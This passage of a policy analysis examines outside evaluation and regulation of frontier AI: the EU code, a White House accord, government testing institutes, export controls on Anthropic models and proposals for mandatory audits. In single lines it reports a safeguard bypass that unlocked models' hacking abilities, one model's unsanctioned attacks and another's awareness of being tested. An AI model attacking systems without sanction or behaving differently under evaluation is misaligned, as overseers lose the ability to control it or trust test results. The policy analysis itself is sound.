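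The code also requires evidence that evaluation results are sound, hold outside the test and can be reproduced, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guide for evaluators. METR (2025) published a free template for a framework in the style of the code, with headings for outside assessors and for "similarly safe or safer" models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers outside evaluators. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show that it does. No leading Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

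Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it signed the code, which requires it to write one and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The code requires a public summary only if that would help assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may have read a Mistral framework that the public hasn't seen. The same applies to the reports that signatories write about each model, including the results of any outside evaluation.

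The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkspur had revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

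The AI Office needs enough experts to use these powers. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the office has hired talented technical staff but calls for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Act's duties also apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may have no obligations to the office for that model until it decides to sell it.

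### The White House accord

American companies have made a promise about outside evaluators similar to the one in the European code, but no law backs theirs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

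Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. The other three signatories were the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Nobody signed for Microsoft or Amazon, though both have published safety frameworks.

The accord sets out four layers of checks. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. A company must have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. It must also partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

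"Operating as intended" is a modest standard. An auditor might find that Larkspur's monitoring system works exactly as designed, even though the design would miss a serious attack. The accord also sets no minimum for what the auditor may see and doesn't require the auditor to publish anything. The company can choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat's factory audits.

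The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei, one of the signatories, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

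The original document had no deadlines. On 3 December the signatories agreed to some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce its controls by 31 December 2026. Each has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date.

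The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies finish the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the deadlines remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The dates are still useful because outsiders will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor.

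### What the government institutes test

CAISI, the US government's testing institute, examines whether frontier models can help with hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It cannot make a company hand over a model, so it signs agreements with developers instead.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that they allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Experts from across the government can take part through a joint task force. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST.

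NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. CAISI has published detailed results for far fewer, and its recent public reports mostly cover Chinese models, so the public rarely learns how American models performed.

CAISI is also exposed to political pressure, even though it doesn't depend on AI companies for money. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its core work stayed largely the same. But Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out as director after four days, and Chris Fall now has the job.

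Britain's institute, AISI, also relies on companies' consent, which limits what it can do, as its incomplete tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards showed. Its research covers more of the dangers from the model itself, such as GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks and Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested. It also publishes more about individual American models than CAISI has recently.

The two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 is an early example of how this works. They had access for a limited period, ran separate tests on hacking, biology and software development, and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December. They published a report 13 days after the release.

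The hacking results show why one government's test isn't enough. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 public challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at the "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. Whether o1 looked like an improvement therefore depended on which team's results a reader saw.

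The version they tested also had trouble using software tools, so the teams had to build workarounds. They warned that a better version might score higher. Britain did not publish its biology findings. The institutes called their results preliminary and said more time and resources could have changed the conclusions. They didn't say whether OpenAI should release the model.

Both institutes belong to an international network that started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and neither the network nor either institute now uses the word "safety" in its name. The network says it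 has refocused on the science of evaluation. It can help its members measure the same things in the same way, but each member's power to demand access to a model depends on its own laws. The EU has that power under the AI Act.

### The June order and the secret framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate process for testing models' hacking abilities. It gave several departments 60 days to create classified benchmarks and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models qualify.

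The order also called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could ask the government whether a model they were building was likely to be covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early and use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

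Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines. The final order rejects that model. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

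The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as checks, before a model's wider release, on what it could do for an attacker. The order doesn't provide for tests of biological risks or misalignment, so a model could pass without anyone in this process checking for either.

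Hardly anyone outside government and the largest companies knows what the framework contains. When the White House announced that the framework was complete, it refused to disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

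The government has a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists basic details still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public might never learn why.

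### How the government stopped two models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration took two of the world's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, off the market. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

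Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the reported cause was another American company telling senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. The bypass gave the researchers unrestricted use of the models' hacking abilities, including finding unknown security flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

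On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. Four days later the department lifted all the controls. Before that, DW reports, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

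Mayer Brown found several parts of the letter legally new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. One of the two legal grounds for the letter concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied worldwide.

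The firm also accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. But even someone who thinks the danger was real can doubt that this was the right law to use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and didn't need to.

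### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI had a new model ready while Anthropic's were still offline. On 26 June, it showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing it to everyone, and said the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". About two weeks later, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single one does. The government decides what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American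 Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, had already called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration can reply that, under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in *this section* authorises mandatory licensing. But that clause doesn't limit the powers that the Commerce Department has, or believes it has, under export law, so the government could comply with it and still stop a release by sending a letter. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the order invokes no statute that would let it create a licence requirement, so the clause only disclaims a power the order couldn't have created anyway.

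A better reason to hesitate over the word "licensing" is that the evidence covers only two companies in one month. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI's delay was shorter. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If the government never intervenes this way again, its actions in June will look more like an emergency response than a licensing system. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether companies now routinely wait for approval.

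It also lacks most of what makes a real licence useful, such as a known standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Center worries that without such rules a president could favour a company in which he had invested, or choose which political party's staff got early access to a new model. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but it points to the administration's separate fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to label a "supply chain risk".

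The secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, the government was presumably satisfied on some points, but customers didn't learn what it had tested, how the model had performed or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result.

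## What could replace voluntary participation?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. But on 4 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026) that nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" that the companies' new controls must monitor. Companies that didn't sign have promised nothing. Other proposals would let someone besides the developer decide what outsiders check, or would put developers that refuse a check at a disadvantage. The table compares the main proposals.

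| Proposal | Who has to take part | Who evaluates | What can follow a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Nothing binding at first; later, no US release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Companies that join | Auditors it accredits, and perhaps its own testers | Not settled |
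| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers of advanced models | Private verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Private verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of advanced models | Government staff inside the company | The government can block the model |
| Approved verifiers with legal protection | Nobody | Private bodies that the government approves | The company doesn't get the protection |
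| Insurance and purchasing rules | Companies that want the cover or the contract | Whoever the insurer or buyer accepts | A higher premium or a lost sale |

### Why FINRA is more than a club

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who work in the industry. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

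Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, a private regulator, so a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably need a public agency to oversee it too.

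Compulsory membership changes the incentives for Larkspur and Kestrel, the fictional developers. Under the original payoffs, each gains one point by skipping outside testing, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than one point makes testing the better choice for both, even if neither trusts the other. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip a test, the penalty must exceed two points. A voluntary club can't impose such a penalty, because members can leave to escape it.

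In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes moving from voluntary to mandatory testing in two stages. At first, developers whose models score above certain thresholds would voluntarily share each new one with a testing body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Companies would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

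Larkspur would no longer pick its evaluator, and in the second stage it couldn't refuse one. But the second stage would be hard to reach. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, and companies could prolong the first stage by disputing the tests. Thirty days is also short. METR spent about that long assessing four companies in early 2026 and reached only the lowest assurance level for three of them.

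Hassabis wanted the body to be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead planned a body with no public regulator above it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that its enforcement powers were still unclear.

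Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and work out how companies should keep promises they have already made. It would also accredit auditors, which could be its most useful job. If it accredited only auditors who insisted on terms like those in AEF-1, a company couldn't find an accredited auditor who asked for less. But three of the companies facing audits would have created the authority that accredits their auditors.

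The working group discussed Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as possible scientific advisers, though it hadn't formally approached everyone on its list. Barnes would bring useful experience, but she would be advising a body set up by companies that METR evaluates.

### Who evaluates, and who can block a release

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluators. Each would also let the government block dangerous models.

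Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private verification organisations doing the evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but said only a law could require them everywhere. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

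If developers hire their own verifiers under either bill, the verifiers will have the same reason to please their clients as the factory auditors in Gujarat did. The regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before any deployment, even internal, so they would also see models that the companies never sell. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft's sponsors also want civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

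Government evaluators wouldn't need a company to invite them back, but they would depend on the administration in power. CAISI's recent history suggests that an administration's priorities could affect what evaluators look for and publish.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Three months earlier, Amodei had wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios'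 *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, which would protect developers from sudden, poorly explained orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. But current tests can establish so little that the government could rarely prove before a release that a catastrophe was imminent. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a better compromise. The government could act first if existing standards had not kept up with a threat, and a court would promptly review its action.

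None of these proposals is law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Private verifiers with public approval

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a system in which the government approves private verifiers, who do most of the testing. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a state version. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a verifier's standards would get some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. A narrower version would protect developers only when users misuse a model.

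Legal protection rewards a company for taking part, which most voluntary schemes don't do. Suppose Larkspur expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $20 million a year on average. If the protection would halve that, and meeting a verifier's standards costs $4 million, Larkspur gains $6 million by joining. A developer unlikely to be sued in California gains nothing, so it stays out. The protection also gives a company less reason to be careful, because people harmed by its model may find it harder to get compensation.

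The government could approve several verifiers and let them compete. Competition might produce better methods, but it might also produce easier standards, since the developers are the customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop among credit-rating agencies for a good grade on their mortgage securities. A state could discourage leniency by withdrawing its approval from a lenient verifier, since all of that verifier's clients would then lose their legal protection.

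*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues against simply having the government pay CAISI to run the tests. It argues that adequate tests don't exist yet and that a licensed market would draw money and talent into inventing them. That is plausible, but developers buy verification because they want to pass. Without a regulator that checks the verifiers' work, much of the new money could go into cheaper certificates instead of better measurement.

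The annual audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would have been simpler, because a large developer couldn't have avoided them by giving up legal protection. But it might still have chosen a lenient auditor, and Illinois's new law also has the developer commission the audit. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

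### Insurers and customers

An insurer can make outside testing a condition of coverage. Suppose Larkspur wants a policy that pays up to $1 billion for harm its models cause. The insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 3% without an outside audit and 1% with one, so an audit cuts its expected payout from $30 million to $10 million. It could offer Larkspur a discount of almost $20 million for an audit that costs perhaps $1 million. The insurer would also want a strict auditor, because it would have to pay any claim.

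But if an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the insurer would still pay only $1 billion, so it would have no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurance therefore does more to prevent frequent, moderate losses than the rare catastrophes that most frontier evaluators study. A developer can also go uninsured unless the law requires coverage, as US law does for nuclear plants.

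Large customers can refuse to buy untested models. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed third-party audits and a purchasing requirement as part of a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that both measures rely on methods that don't exist yet.

A government can set purchasing rules without creating a new regulator, and it can apply them to foreign suppliers as easily as to domestic ones. But a developer that sells mainly to consumers can ignore the rules, and the buyer learns only about the product it buys, not about a stronger model that the developer uses internally. Purchasing rules also don't guarantee that the evaluator is independent. The US government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services has long relied on accredited private assessors, but the cloud companies hire the assessors who evaluate them.

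### Foreign developers and open weights

A country can regulate a foreign developer that sells there. Hassabis wants his framework to cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. If a Chinese developer didn't submit its model, American regulators could order cloud providers and app stores to stop offering it. But they couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded or stop a hacker abroad from running one. A developer with few paying customers in the United States also has little reason to hand over a model a month early.

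The three companies' own authority would cover fewer developers at first. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be part of its first round of assessments, though it could include them later if their models cross its capability threshold. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will instead become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its standards. Open-source developers could escape the early checks and later have to meet standards written for closed models.

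Compulsory testing before release would be especially valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But only the government of the country where the developer works can reliably enforce it. Binding checks on Moonshot or DeepSeek would have to come from the Chinese government, perhaps through an agreement with other governments. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, but they have not yet agreed on who would inspect whom.

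### Should outside checks stay voluntary?

ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Someone can accept this and want much more outside testing, yet still oppose making it compulsory.

The best argument against requiring frontier models to pass a safety test before release is that the tests are immature. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would flag 4 dangerous models and 19 acceptable ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would be wrong 19 times out of 23, and would still approve one dangerous model. That approval could be worse than no test, because customers would be less cautious and the developer could cite it in court.

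These numbers are less worrying if a flag leads to a closer look rather than a ban. The regulator would then examine 23 models in depth instead of 100, and most of the delays would be short. Much of an audit can also be done with existing methods. For example, ordinary records can show whether Larkspur switched on its monitoring system or hid an incident. Legislators could make that kind of audit compulsory now and wait for better tests before setting a pass mark. These arguments are weaker for licensing, because a licensing regulator has to decide about every model, including those it can't test properly.

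Qualified auditors are scarce. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, so the same work at twelve developers would take about six. That assessment addressed a fairly narrow question about the pace of research. If a full audit covered ten such questions, auditing all twelve developers would take more than 60 person-years. The specialised evaluators had perhaps a few hundred staff in early 2026, most of them presumably busy already. If every developer needed an audit at once, many would end up with auditors who didn't know what to look for.

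That is a good reason to start with the few largest developers and give everyone else more time. It is a weaker reason to keep participation voluntary, because people are more likely to train for this work if they know that companies will have to buy it. Illinois has given developers until 2028.

Each evaluator with deep access gives thieves and spies another way in, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that evaluators are targets. A law that required ten companies to admit several teams each would create dozens of new opportunities. Regulators can reduce the danger by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's own computers and to meet security standards, which nobody can currently impose on the whole industry. An evaluator could still leak what they remember, but developers already take that risk with thousands of employees, and a few dozen vetted outsiders would add little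 to it.

Compulsory audits could also make companies less candid. A company that invites METR in may show it a worrying, half-finished result. If the same result could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to see it first. The nuclear industry deals with this by keeping its confidential peer reviews separate from the public regulator's inspections. AI companies could do the same, with compulsory audits of the basics and separate voluntary research.

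Large companies might shape mandatory rules in their own favor, since they have staff to help write them. The rules could also hurt smaller companies, because a $1 million audit that Google could easily afford could ruin a startup. Hassabis would therefore exempt models below the frontier, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its requirements to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large companies can shape a voluntary system too. Three of the largest developers are designing the industry's standards authority, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, notes that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. When a public agency writes rules, smaller companies can at least read the drafts and challenge the final rules in court.

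Finally, rules go out of date. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say, and might have missed AI agents used inside the companies that made them. Legislators can leave the details to a regulator, and Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. ARI would never let standards fall below a level already set. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but it could also keep a useless test in place because dropping it would look like a retreat.

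Slow starts are harder to fix. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay three to eight months behind the best closed ones, then within eight months of the act passing, anyone could download a model as capable as the best one available when it passed. Those rules would still be at least ten months away. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but would have to decide when to use them before most of the new testing system existed.
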